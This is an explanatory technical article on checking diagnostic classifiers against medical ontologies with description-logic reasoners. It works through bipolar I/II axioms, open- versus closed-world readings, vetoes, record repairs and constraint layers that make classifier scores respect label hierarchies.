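# Checking the Outputs of Diagnostic Classifiers Against Medical Ontologies

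## Diagnostic classifiers, medical ontologies and reasoners

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a list of symptoms, and outputs one or more diagnoses. Developers give it past cases with the correct diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match those diagnoses reasonably well, so nobody writes its diagnostic rules by hand. Specialists do write a medical ontology by hand. It contains the terms of a field and logical statements, called axioms, about how the terms relate, for example that everyone with pneumonia has a lung disease. A reasoner is software that computes what follows from the axioms and whether they contradict one another.

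A reasoner can use an ontology to check a classifier's diagnosis. Someone translates the diagnosis and the patient's record into the ontology's terms, and the reasoner computes whether the diagnosis, the record and the ontology's axioms can all be true at once. If they can't, at least one of them contains a mistake. Passing the check doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct, because a wrong diagnosis can also be consistent with the record.

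### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers compute a score for each diagnosis, then convert the scores into labels. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) defines a model as a function m that gives each class A a score m_A(x) between 0 and 1 for each input x. The model predicts A for x when the score exceeds a user-chosen threshold θ.

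A classifier's scores are not necessarily probabilities, though they look like them. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checker that compares a written X-ray report with a classifier's scores for nine findings, including pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The classifier rescales its scores so that 0.5 is its decision threshold. The checker treats scores of 0.6 and above as high and 0.2 and below as low, and raises no flag for scores in between. The study did not validate these numbers as clinical probabilities, so a score of 0.6 for pneumonia does not mean that six in ten patients with that score have it.

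Some classifiers output exactly one label, usually the one with the highest score. That label cannot conflict with another output, but it can conflict with the patient's record, for instance if the definition of the diagnosis excludes something that happened to the patient last year. Multi-label classifiers, which are common in radiology because one X-ray can show several things at once, apply the threshold to each label separately, so they can also output two labels that cannot both be true.

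Ordinary training does nothing specific to prevent this. The usual objective for a multi-label classifier is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that the training procedure tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \left[ -t_j \log p_j - (1 - t_j)\log(1 - p_j) \right]$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if the patient has label $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the classifier's score for that label. The penalty is a sum of terms that each contain only one label, so no term penalizes two particular scores for being high together. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) expresses this in logical form by describing independent multi-label classification as having background knowledge that is always true, which makes every combination of labels valid. With nine findings, 2⁹ = 512 outputs are permitted, including any that are medically impossible.

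Good training helps prevent contradictory diagnoses, since the right answers in the training cases presumably do not contradict each other, but even perfect scores would not rule out contradictions. If the scores were exact probabilities, those of two mutually exclusive diagnoses would add up to at most 1, so they could not both exceed a threshold of 0.5. But a screening service may well set the threshold at 0.3 to miss fewer cases. A patient with correct scores of 0.45 for one diagnosis and 0.40 for the other would then get both labels.

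Moon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation*, measured how often a classifier's scores respect a hierarchy of labels. They trained the classifier with 54 labels on three levels: regions such as the lung, sub-regions such as the lower left lung, and findings such as pneumonia. They wanted no finding to score higher than its location. With only a label-by-label penalty, the scores followed this rule along every anatomically possible path in 64.89% of test images, and the thresholded labels did so in 91.96%. Adding a second penalty, for findings that score high where their location scores low, raised the figures to 78.72% and 97.57%.

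These percentages can include predictions that involve no logical contradiction. Pneumonia can occur in either lung, so a sensible prediction of pneumonia in the left lung only will break the order on the path through the right lung, and Moon and colleagues' measure counts that image as a failure. Still, the rise suggests that the ordinary objective does not enforce the hierarchy by itself.

Classifiers learn regularities from their data. In *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025), the label "No Finding" correlates negatively with the abnormalities, and an added module learns to raise or lower one label's score based on the others. But the module learns only a tendency, so the classifier will still output both "No Finding" and a collapsed lung if both scores are high enough.

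### Axioms and patient facts

Before software can rule out a combination of diagnoses, someone has to state, in a language the software can process, that the combination is impossible. Ontologies use description logics for this. These are formal languages whose designers limited what they can express so that a program can always compute what follows from a set of statements. *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics* (Glimm and Kazakov) divides the vocabulary into classes (sets of things), roles (relations between two things) and names for individuals. Here, a diagnosis is a class of patients, so Pneumonia is the set of people who have pneumonia. Many terminologies classify disorders rather than patients and need a further role to connect the two, but the logic works in the same way.

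A subclass axiom, A ⊑ B, states that everything in A is also in B. For example, Pneumonia ⊑ LungDisease means that everyone with pneumonia has a lung disease. *Taxlifier* (2026) organises chest X-ray labels on this principle, so that whenever a disease is present, its parent disease is present too. Not every parent in a label hierarchy meets this standard. *Clinically-Inspired Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-rays with a Penalty-Based Loss Function* (2025) groups pneumonia with edema, consolidation and pleural effusion under "Fluid Accumulation", and justifies parent–child links partly on the grounds that some conditions lead to others, as consolidation can precede pneumonia. That may be a good reason to link two scores during training, but it is a poor reason to write an axiom, because an axiom admits no exceptions and "can precede" is a different relation from "is a".

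Patient facts are statements about one patient in the same vocabulary. Pneumonia(p) means that patient p has pneumonia, and hasHad(p, e) means that p has had the episode e. A classifier's output also becomes such a statement once its score passes the threshold. The reasoner treats a diagnosis from a neural network the same way as an entry by a consultant psychiatrist.

A disjointness axiom states that nothing can belong to two given classes at once. The example that will serve from here on comes from psychiatry. Bipolar disorder involves episodes of depression and of abnormally raised mood. In a manic episode the mood and energy are extreme, a hypomanic episode is a milder form, and a mixed episode combines prominent manic and depressive symptoms. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, report how ICD-11, the current International Classification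 of Diseases of the World Health Organization (WHO), separates the two main types. Bipolar I requires a manic or mixed episode. Bipolar II requires that there has been none. Let ManicHistory be the class of people who have had at least one manic or mixed episode, counting a present one. The rule then takes two axioms:

BipolarI ⊑ ManicHistory

BipolarII ⊓ ManicHistory ⊑ ⊥

The first means "everyone with bipolar I has had a manic or mixed episode". In the second, ⊓ means "and" and ⊥ is the class with no members, so the whole formula means "nobody with bipolar II has had a manic or mixed episode".

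The exact wording of the source matters when someone writes such axioms. WHO's *Bipolar disorder* (2025), a fact sheet for the public, describes people with type II as having no history of manic episodes but doesn't mention mixed episodes. CISMeF's *Bipolar type II disorder*, a Rouen University Hospital page that reproduces the ICD-11 definition, excludes people with a history of either manic or mixed episodes. A check based on the fact sheet would therefore accept a bipolar II diagnosis for a patient who has had a mixed episode. Severus and Bauer (2020), in *Diagnosing bipolar disorders*, confirm that for bipolar I, ICD-11 requires at least one past or present manic or mixed episode.

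The two axioms are also incomplete. Bipolar II requires at least one hypomanic and one depressive episode, and neither axiom mentions these. According to Severus and Bauer, a past manic episode makes bipolar I the required diagnosis, but a reasoner cannot infer this from the first axiom, BipolarI ⊑ ManicHistory, which means only that every patient with bipolar I has had a manic episode. The axioms also carry no dates. A patient correctly diagnosed with bipolar II ten years ago may since have had a first manic episode and now have bipolar I. If someone gives the reasoner both labels from that patient's record without regard to when each applied, it will report a contradiction even though both diagnoses were correct when made.

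Most of what a reasoner computes depends on two notions, the first of which is consistency. A set of statements is consistent if it has at least one model, meaning a possible situation, with its individuals sorted into classes and linked by roles, in which every statement holds. The two axioms and BipolarII(p) are consistent because they all hold in a situation where p has bipolar II and has never had a manic or mixed episode. Adding ManicHistory(p) makes the set inconsistent, because all four statements cannot hold in the same situation.

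A statement is entailed if it holds in every model of the axioms and facts. For example, BipolarI(p) and the first axiom entail ManicHistory(p). Together, the two axioms also entail BipolarI ⊓ BipolarII ⊑ ⊥, which means that no one can have both types, although neither axiom states this. The first axiom implies that anyone with bipolar I has had a manic or mixed episode, and the second rules out such an episode for anyone with bipolar II. Even so, a program that a language model wrote for Kim and Wang output both labels for some patients.

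An inconsistent set of statements entails every statement, because it has no models and so no model in which a given statement is false. If a patient's record already contradicts itself, a reasoner can derive from it both that the patient has bipolar I and that the patient does not. It therefore makes sense to check the record for consistency before adding a diagnosis to it.

### How a reasoner works

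The tableau method, the most common method for the richer description logics, tries to build a single situation that satisfies all the facts and axioms, since there are infinitely many possible situations and no program can check them one by one. The reasoner starts from the stated facts and applies rules that add whatever the axioms require. If an axiom requires a patient to have had some episode and the facts contain none, the reasoner adds one. If a statement has the form "this or that", the reasoner picks one alternative and continues. It stops when nothing remains to add, which means it has found a model, or when it reaches a clash, which means some individual belongs to ⊥ or to both a class and its negation.

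Suppose a patient's record mentions a single episode e of raised mood but doesn't specify whether it was manic or hypomanic. The classifier outputs bipolar II. The reasoner first tries "manic", which places the patient in ManicHistory and clashes with BipolarII. It then goes back and tries "hypomanic". This causes no clash, so the construction finishes and the statements are consistent. Now suppose the notes add that the episode markedly impaired the patient's functioning. The ICD-11 definition that CISMeF reproduces describes hypomanic episodes as not severe enough to cause such impairment, and an ontology can include this as another disjointness axiom. The second attempt then also ends in a clash, and with no alternatives left, the reasoner reports an inconsistency. The diagnosis contradicts the record only if every attempt fails, since a single failure may just mean that the reasoner picked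 the wrong alternative.

The same procedure tests entailment. To check whether the facts entail that p has had a manic or mixed episode, the reasoner adds the statement that p has not had one and looks for a model. If no model exists, the facts entail the original statement. Glimm and Kazakov prove that the standard reasoning tasks all reduce to one another in this way, so a program that can test consistency can do the others with small changes.

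Sattler, Stevens and Lord (2014), in *How does a reasoner work?*, reserve the word "reasoner" for software whose method is sound (whatever it derives follows), complete (it finds everything that follows) and certain to stop. If an axiom gives every animal a parent that is also an animal, a naive tableau program would keep adding ancestors forever, so real reasoners detect the repetition and stop. An implementation of a method with these properties can still have bugs. It can also be slow. Glimm and Kazakov derive a time bound for testing a single class expression that grows exponentially with the expression's length, even without an ontology, though in practice well-optimised programs often do far better than such bounds.

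Large medical terminologies often use a smaller language, EL, for which a simpler method suffices. EL has "and" (⊓) and "some" (∃), but no "or", no "not" and no "only". Without "or" there is nothing to guess, and an EL reasoner such as ELK just applies a handful of rules over and over until they yield nothing new. One of the rules that Sattler and colleagues describe goes as follows, with classes from the bipolar example:

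- BipolarI ⊑ ∃hasHad.ManicOrMixedEpisode (everyone with bipolar I has had some manic or mixed episode)
- ManicOrMixedEpisode ⊑ MoodEpisode (every manic or mixed episode is a mood episode)
- therefore BipolarI ⊑ ∃hasHad.MoodEpisode (everyone with bipolar I has had some mood episode)

The rule is justified because its conclusion is true in every model of the two axioms. In any such model, the first axiom guarantees that a person with bipolar I has had a manic or mixed episode, and the second makes that episode a mood episode. The axioms therefore entail that everyone with bipolar I has had a mood episode.

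Basic EL is poorly suited to checking classifier outputs because nothing written in it can be inconsistent. Every EL axiom and fact is true in a world with a single object that belongs to every class and stands in every relation to itself, so even medically absurd statements have a model. The bipolar II axiom can produce an inconsistency only because it contains ⊥, which basic EL lacks. Adding ⊥ to the language makes inconsistency possible and adds little computation, since the rules still involve no guessing. But someone still has to write the disjointness axioms, and SNOMED CT, one of the largest clinical terminologies, has historically not included them.

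### Missing information

Medical records are full of gaps, and the result of a check depends on how it treats them. Description logics use the open-world reading, which treats missing information about an individual as unknown, not as false (*A Survey on how Description Logic Ontologies Benefit from Formal Concept Analysis*, 2011). Databases and many rule-based programs use the closed-world reading, which treats whatever is not recorded as false. Kim and Wang's example program for encoding diagnostic criteria uses the closed-world reading. It is written in Datalog, a logic programming language, and sets a patient's count of core symptoms to 0 when the input lists none.

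For the bipolar axioms the choice of reading makes a difference in one situation:

| Record on manic or mixed episodes | Classifier's label | Open-world reading | Closed-world reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists one | Bipolar II | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| States that there has never been one | Bipolar I | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Contains nothing | Bipolar II | Consistent | Consistent |
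| Contains nothing | Bipolar I | Consistent | Contradiction |

In the last row, an open-world reasoner accepts the label and infers an unrecorded manic or mixed episode. A closed-world program treats the empty record as proof that there was no such episode and finds a contradiction. This could lead it to reject a correct diagnosis for a new patient whose old notes are at another hospital. Under the open-world reading, however, a classifier that assigns bipolar I without any evidence will pass. Neither reading helps in the third row if the patient did have a manic episode elsewhere.

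The classifier's output requires a similar choice, which is easier to overlook. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use the example of a classifier that labels a radiological image "stomach" but not "gastrointestinal system", although the first implies the second. They call this a logical violation, which it is only if a missing label counts as a denial. An open-world reasoner given only the fact "stomach" adds "gastrointestinal system" and reports no inconsistency. Whoever connects a classifier to a reasoner therefore has to decide whether a score below the threshold becomes a negative statement or no statement, and the same scores can pass under one policy and fail under the other.

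The X-ray report checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* has a category for findings that the classifier scores highly but the report does not affirm. In 58 of the test items in that category, the report does not mention the finding, and in 56 it explicitly denies it. Both kinds may deserve a radiologist's attention, but on the open-world reading only the 56 denials contradict the classifier.

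### Rejecting, adjusting and explaining

Developers can use such a check in three ways. The simplest is to veto, which means withholding any classifier output that contradicts the axioms and patient facts. The second is to adjust the scores so that the final labels obey the axioms. In the stomach example, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz replace the score for "gastrointestinal system" with the larger of the two scores, so 0.7 for "stomach" and 0.4 for "gastrointestinal system" become 0.7 and 0.7. They also change the training to account for this step. The third is to explain the contradiction by finding a justification, a smallest set of axioms and facts that suffices to produce it. If a classifier outputs both types of bipolar disorder for p, the justification consists of the two labels and the two bipolar axioms, and removing any one of these four leaves the rest consistent.

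## How a consistency check rejects a diagnosis, and what that proves

Call the ontology's axioms O, the patient facts F and the classifier's proposed diagnosis d. A checker with the power to veto d works in four steps:

1. A person or a program translates the patient's record into F.
2. The reasoner tests whether O and F are consistent without d. If they aren't, the checker stops and reports an error in the record or the ontology.
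3. The reasoner adds d and tests again. If the result is inconsistent, O and F refute d, and the checker vetoes it.
4. If the result is consistent, the reasoner replaces d with its negation, ¬d, and tests once more. An inconsistency now means that O and F entail d. Otherwise d is undetermined.

A diagnosis passes the consistency check if it is either entailed or undetermined. An undetermined result is much weaker than an entailed one, but under the open-world reading it doesn't count against the diagnosis. With only the two bipolar axioms, facts about mood episodes never entail either type of bipolar disorder, because neither axiom gives sufficient conditions for a diagnosis. If an ontology does contain such conditions and a patient's record meets them, the diagnosis already follows from the ontology and the record, so the classifier isn't needed for that patient.

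Step 1 takes more than copying the patient's history into F. Kim and Wang made up 30 patients to test diagnostic software on mood disorders. Patient 12's history lists two hypomanic episodes and nothing more severe. The current symptoms include 2.5 weeks of euphoria or irritability, about three weeks of raised activity and racing thoughts, and a reduced need for sleep. Under the ICD-11 criteria, these symptoms amount to a manic episode. If the translator copies only the history into F, ManicHistory(p) will be missing and a wrong label of bipolar II will pass the check. To prevent this, either someone has to recognise the manic episode or the ontology needs axioms that derive it from the symptoms.

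A classifier that outputs several labels needs its labels tested together as well as individually. With an empty record, bipolar I and bipolar II each pass alone, but O refutes the pair. This proves that at least one label is wrong, but not which one. Facts in the patient's record sometimes identify the wrong label. In Kim and Wang's study, one program, written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave both labels to four of the 30 patients. Three of the four have had a mixed episode, so testing each label individually refutes bipolar II and leaves bipolar I, the correct diagnosis. For the fourth, who has bipolar II, the two axioms refute neither label alone.

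### Records that already contradict the ontology

Step 2 is necessary because an inconsistent set of statements entails every statement. Suppose F contains BipolarII(p) from an old letter and ManicHistory(p) from a recent hospital stay. Together these contradict O, so adding any diagnosis, even a broken wrist, produces an inconsistent set. A checker without step 2 would veto every output for this patient. If 3% of patients had such records and the classifier was right 90% of the time, the checker would veto about 27 correct diagnoses per 1,000 outputs, and these vetoes would look the same as its others.

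Contradictory records are probably common enough to worry about. *Why not?* (2025), a paper on reasoning with faulty data, describes the data in practical ontology-based applications as rarely free of errors. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) traces many contradictions to programs that extract facts from text and to merging data from sources with different conventions. Both kinds of error can easily arise in medical records. For example, a program that reads "mother treated for mania" might wrongly record ManicHistory(p) for the patient.

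Nentidis and colleagues also distinguish between contradictions among the axioms, contradictions among the facts, and contradictions that arise only when the two are combined. Testing O alone and F alone tells these cases apart. Since O is the same for every patient, developers need to test it only when they change it.

Stopping at step 2 leaves the new diagnosis unchecked, even if the contradiction has nothing to do with it. The checker could instead veto d only when every repair of the patient's record refutes it. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) defines a repair as a set of recorded facts that is consistent with the axioms but would become inconsistent if any other recorded fact were added. The example has two repairs, one without the old diagnosis and one without the manic episode.

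Suppose the record also states that the patient has never had any symptom of schizophrenia for as long as a month. ICD-11 requires at least two such symptoms for a month or more. If O includes that criterion, both repairs refute schizophrenia, so the checker can reject it despite the inconsistency about bipolar disorder. A new label of bipolar II would pass, because only the repair that keeps the manic episode refutes it.

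This caution requires more computation. According to the 2026 paper, deciding whether a patient's membership of a class follows from every repair is coNP-complete even in EL with ⊥. Every known method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case, although ordinary reasoning in that language is fast. A contradiction can also have many possible fixes. Rodler (2016), in *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics*, cites a faulty knowledge base of only 1,300 formulas with 1,782 minimal sets of formulas that someone could delete or change to fix it. His solution is to have the software question an expert, choosing each question so that the answer eliminates some of these sets. For the patient above, it would be enough to ask whether the person has ever had a manic or mixed episode.

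### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the reasoner correctly finds that O, F and d are inconsistent. Then there is no situation in which all three are true, so d is false in every situation where O and F are true. This means that O and F entail ¬d.

This is a special case of the link between consistency and entailment that Glimm and Kazakov prove for all classes. When the check rejects bipolar II, the class is "people without bipolar II".

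If every axiom in O and every fact in F is true, the patient's actual condition is one of the situations the proof covers, so d is false. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's training, accuracy or score, so a score of 0.99 for d doesn't weaken it. But the proof concerns d as the ontology defines it, and it applies to the classifier's label only if the label means the same thing.

If the checker rejects a correct diagnosis whose label has the right meaning, then at least one axiom or fact is false, or the reasoner made an error.

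A rejection depends only on the statements that produce the contradiction. If ManicHistory(p) is true and nobody with bipolar II has had a manic or mixed episode, then p does not have bipolar II, however many mistakes the rest of the ontology contains. Nobody can vouch for every statement in a large ontology (SNOMED CT had over 395,000 terms when Rodler wrote in 2016), but someone who doubts a particular rejection needs to check only the few statements behind it, provided the consistency checker can list them.

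A false axiom can look perfectly reasonable. Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro (2020), in *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics*, use the human heart as an example. It is usually on the left side of the chest, but in people with a condition called situs inversus it is on the right. Suppose an ontology contains these four statements:

- Every human has a heart on the left.
- Everyone with situs inversus is human.
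- Everyone with situs inversus has a heart on the right.
- Nobody has a heart on the left and a heart on the right.

The four statements are consistent, since they can all be true if nobody has situs inversus. But they also entail that nobody has it, so the checker will reject this diagnosis for every patient who does. Step 2 finds a problem only if F already records where the patient's heart is.

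Developers can find such axioms in advance by testing each diagnosis with O alone, which takes one consistency test per label. Glimm and Kazakov describe a class that cannot have members as a common symptom of a modelling error. But the test only catches axioms that exclude a disease altogether. If an axiom is wrong for one pneumonia patient in a thousand, the class Pneumonia can still have the other 999 as members, so it passes the test.

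Ordinary description logics cannot express "usually". Bonatti and colleagues describe an extension, DL^N, that lets developers write default axioms, which more specific axioms override when the two conflict. For example, an axiom about people with situs inversus overrides the default that humans have the heart on the left.

### What happens when axioms or facts are missing

The admissible diagnoses are those that one can add to O and F without contradiction. Write Adm(O, F) for the set of them. If someone deletes some of the axioms and facts, leaving a smaller ontology O′ and a smaller set of facts F′, then

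$$\mathrm{Adm}(O, F) \subseteq \mathrm{Adm}(O', F').$$

This holds because, for any diagnosis d in Adm(O, F), there is a situation in which O, F and d are all true. Every statement in O′ and F′ also belongs to O or F, so O′, F′ and d are all true in that situation too, and d is in Adm(O′, F′). Deleting statements can therefore add admissible diagnoses but never remove one. The underlying property, which logicians call monotonicity, is that adding statements never invalidates a conclusion.

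Now suppose that O and F are true but have gaps. The patient's actual condition makes O, F and the correct diagnosis true together, so the correct diagnosis is admissible. Under the open-world reading, gaps can therefore make the checker miss a wrong diagnosis, but they never make it veto a correct one. For example, a checker with no axioms or facts accepts every diagnosis, including wrong ones.

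The checker should run again when new test results arrive, because a diagnosis that passed earlier may now fail. Adding to the record can't reverse a veto, so a vetoed diagnosis needs another check only if someone corrects or withdraws a fact or an axiom.

A checker can also safely look at only part of the data, if missing some errors is acceptable, because any contradiction it finds there is also a contradiction in the full data. Nentidis and colleagues describe a method that saves time by dividing the facts into one portion per individual and checking the portions in parallel. In their example, the data contain one person under two names, Bob and Bobby, along with a statement that both names belong to the same person. The method misses the contradiction because detecting it requires facts from both portions. It could miss a contradiction about a patient with two record numbers for the same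 reason.

None of this applies to closed-world checks, where deleting a true record of a manic episode can make the check reject a diagnosis of bipolar I. Glimm and Kazakov also restrict their monotonicity result to logics with the classical definition of entailment, which excludes DL^N. In DL^N, deleting the axiom that people with situs inversus have the heart on the right adds a conclusion, because the default that humans have the heart on the left then applies to them again.

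### The bipolar example with three patients

Kim and Wang also gave the patients' data directly to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 in October and November 2024 and asked for diagnoses. These language models have long been superseded, but their mistakes make good test cases for the two bipolar axioms. A checker can treat a language model's answer like any other classifier's label.

GPT-4o diagnosed patient 12 with bipolar II. If the translator has recognised the current manic episode, F contains ManicHistory(p). O and F are consistent, so the checker moves to step 3 and adds BipolarII(p), which contradicts the second bipolar axiom. The checker correctly vetoes the diagnosis, since the patient has bipolar I.

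Patient 11 has had one hypomanic episode and now has two symptoms, talkativeness and euphoria or irritability, that don't amount to a second. None of the four mood disorders in the study fits, but all three models output bipolar II. That label passes the consistency check because the record contains no manic or mixed episode. It would pass even if the ontology also required a depressive episode, because the reasoner would treat the missing episode as unrecorded.

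Patient 1 has had one depressive and one hypomanic episode and has bipolar II. Gemini answered bipolar I. The diagnosis passes because the reasoner again assumes an unrecorded episode, this time a manic or mixed one. The check would reject the diagnosis only if F contained a statement that the patient has never had such an episode, perhaps recorded by a psychiatrist who asked.

Across all 30 patients, the three models gave 24 wrong diagnoses in total, and gave no diagnosis in six more cases that called for one. Going by Kim and Wang's results, the two bipolar axioms refute only one of the 24, the bipolar II label for patient 12. They refute none of the correct diagnoses, as the monotonicity argument implies for axioms that are true but incomplete.

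More axioms would help the check reject wrong diagnoses. Eight of the wrong answers were "single episode depressive disorder" for patients with recurrent depressive disorder. An axiom that nobody with the single-episode diagnosis has had two depressive episodes could refute all eight, but only if F also states that the two recorded episodes are different. Description logics allow two names to refer to the same thing, and in one of Glimm and Kazakov's example models "john" and "mary" are the same object. Without the extra statement, the reasoner can treat the two episodes as one, and the diagnosis passes the check.

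### Counting the errors that remain

Real records contain false facts, so some vetoes will be wrong. In an invented but fairly plausible case, a classifier produces 1,000 diagnoses, 100 of them wrong. The checker vetoes 25 of the wrong ones and, because of false facts, 9 correct ones.

That makes 34 vetoes, of which 25 (74%) are right. The other 966 diagnoses pass, and 75 of these are wrong. The check lowers the error rate among diagnoses that reach a clinician from 10% to 7.8%, which is useful but leaves three quarters of the original errors.

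It may seem surprising that a quarter of the vetoes are wrong, given that false facts affect only 9 of 900 correct diagnoses, or 1%. The reason is that there are nine times as many correct diagnoses as wrong ones, so a small rate of wrong vetoes applies to a large number of cases. If e is the classifier's error rate, c the share of wrong diagnoses that the checker vetoes and w the share of correct diagnoses that it vetoes, then

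$$\text{share of vetoes that are right} = \frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)\,w}.$$

A better classifier makes this share smaller. The table keeps c at 25% and w at 1% and changes only the number of errors:

| Per 1,000 diagnoses | 100 errors | 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses vetoed | 25 | 5 |
| Correct diagnoses vetoed | 9 | about 10 |
| Vetoes that are right | 74% | about 34% |
| Errors among diagnoses that pass | 7.8% | about 1.5% |

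With the better classifier, about two vetoes in three are wrong, although neither the ontology nor the records have got any worse. A hospital that upgrades its classifier may therefore need to clean up its patient facts, or at least stop treating a veto as near-certain. (In reality c and w would probably change too, since the errors of a better classifier may be of a different kind.)

For comparison, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues report in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) that 88–100% of the alarms from their checks were right. They tested these checks, which are short programs rather than ontologies, on television news, self-driving cars, traffic video and heart recordings. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a common heart-rhythm disorder, so a classifier that switches rapidly between "fibrillation"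 and "normal" has made a mistake somewhere.

I don't expect those percentages to carry over to ontology checks on medical records, because Kang and colleagues wrote their checks for errors that developers had already noticed. The percentages also measure only how often an alarm is right, and a check can score 100% on that while missing nearly every error. Their checks often found errors that the model had made with high confidence, some above the 90th percentile of its confidence scores. A hospital that sends only low-scoring diagnoses to a doctor would miss such errors, but a veto can catch some of them because it doesn't depend on the score.

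### What to do after a veto

The simplest response is to abstain, which means giving no diagnosis for that patient. In the invented case, this withholds 25 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones. The harm depends on how people interpret the missing diagnosis. If a screening program withholds a correct finding of a collapsed lung and the doctor takes the empty result for an all-clear, abstaining has done more harm than most wrong labels would. The system should at least show that it withheld a diagnosis.

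Sending the vetoed cases to a clinician requires 34 reviews per 1,000 diagnoses in the same example. If the clinician gets all of them right, 75 errors remain among the 1,000 patients, or 7.5%. The clinician shouldn't assume that the classifier was wrong, because in 9 of the 34 cases the mistake is in the record. Correcting the record can also prevent another wrong veto at the patient's next visit. Kang and colleagues found that several groups wanted to use their checks on human-assigned labels as well as on a model's output.

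Reviewed cases can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues used alarms to select which cases people should label next. They report that this cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with selecting the cases where the model was least certain.

A rejected diagnosis can be replaced with the classifier's next admissible label without human review. In the invented case, the rejected diagnoses include 25 wrong ones and 9 correct ones. Suppose that each patient has exactly one correct diagnosis and that the replacement is right for a share q of the 25. The replacements for the 9 correct diagnoses must all be wrong, so the number of correct diagnoses changes from 900 to 891 + 25q. Replacing labels is therefore better than having no checker only if q is above 36%.

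The replacement may not be that good. Suppose a classifier gives a patient with a recorded manic episode a score of 0.48 for bipolar II, 0.30 for recurrent depressive disorder and 0.22 for bipolar I. The checker rejects bipolar II and accepts the next label, recurrent depressive disorder, but only because the ontology has no axiom excluding that diagnosis for people who have had a manic episode. The correct diagnosis, bipolar I, is ranked third. An incomplete ontology admits too many diagnoses, and the replacement is then selected from them by the classifier's ranking, which was already wrong about the top label.

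Developers can also build the replacement into the classifier. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, convert an ontology into a circuit, a network of sums and products that outputs 0 for any combination of statements that contradicts the ontology. The circuit can be a hard constraint, which forms part of the classifier and guarantees a consistent prediction, or a soft constraint, which only supplies a penalty during training and so still lets the classifier contradict an imprecise ontology. With the four heart statements as a hard constraint, a classifier could never output situs inversus. It would give another label instead, so no veto would alert anyone to the false axiom.

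## Using medical axioms to adjust a classifier's scores

Developers can also apply the axioms to the classifier's scores before converting them into labels, whereas a veto doesn't use the scores. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz do this by adding a layer that makes the network's scores satisfy the axioms. Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza (2026), in *Introducing DeepEL (Extended Abstract)*, leave the classifiers unchanged and calculate how likely each diagnosis is after using the ontology to exclude impossible combinations of outputs.

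### A layer that raises the parent's score

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz start from an ordinary network that gives every class a score h. Their added layer turns these into final scores m. For the axiom Pneumonia ⊑ LungDisease, pneumonia is the child and lung disease the parent, and the layer computes

$$m_{\text{child}} = h_{\text{child}}, \qquad m_{\text{parent}} = \max(h_{\text{parent}},\, h_{\text{child}}).$$

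In a larger hierarchy, each class gets the highest of its own original score and those of all its descendants. No child can then score higher than its parent, so if all classes share a threshold, the labels include lung disease whenever they include pneumonia. This is true for every patient and network, even an untrained one. The model is called a "coherent hierarchical multi-label classification neural network", or C-HMCNN.

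Developers can put the layer on top of a finished classifier. If they train the network with the layer in place, however, they need a different penalty, because ordinary cross-entropy can push scores in the wrong direction. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's example, the child scores 0.3 and the parent 0.1, and the correct answer is the parent without the child. In the lung example, this would be a patient with a lung disease other than pneumonia. The layer raises the lung disease score to 0.3, and the cross-entropy penalty on the final scores becomes

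$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln(1 - h_{\text{child}}) - \ln(h_{\text{child}}).$$

The parent's score no longer appears in the penalty, because the child's score has replaced it in the second term. To lower the penalty, training raises a score if the penalty's derivative with respect to it is negative and lowers the score if the derivative is positive. For the pneumonia score the derivative is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 ≈ −1.9, so training raises it, although the patient doesn't have pneumonia. For the lung disease score the derivative is 0, so the score that needs to rise stays at 0.1. If training used only this case, it would keep raising the pneumonia score until it reached 0.5.

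The replacement, which they call the max constraint loss, multiplies the child's score by the child's correct label (1 or 0) inside the term for a parent that the patient has. Here that label is 0, so the parent's own score comes back:

$$\text{CLoss} = -\ln(1 - h_{\text{child}}) - \ln(h_{\text{parent}}).$$

The derivatives are now 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 for pneumonia and −1/0.1 = −10 for lung disease, so training lowers the score of the false label and raises the score of the true one. If the patient did have pneumonia, the pneumonia score would stay in the loss term for lung disease, and the network could learn to recognise lung disease partly by recognising pneumonia. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that with this loss the derivative never has the wrong sign, whatever the hierarchy.

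The fault in ordinary cross-entropy gets worse as hierarchies get deeper, which matters in medicine because a disease can have many broader classes. Suppose a false label has n broader classes that are all true and all score lower than it does. The derivative of the loss with respect to the false label's score h is then 1/(1 − h) − n/h, which stays negative until h reaches n/(n + 1). That threshold is 0.5 with one broader class and about 0.91 with ten.

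### Rules with several conditions

A second model, the coherent-by-construction network (CCN), accepts rules with several conditions, some of them negative. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's example, a medical image that shows the abdomen but not its middle or upper part must show the lower part. The layer scores a rule's conditions together by taking the lowest of their individual scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the score for "not A" is 1 minus the score for A. If the network gives 0.9 to abdomen, 0.2 to the middle part and 0.3 to the upper part, the conditions score min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7. The layer then raises a score of 0.4 for the lower abdomen to 0.7.

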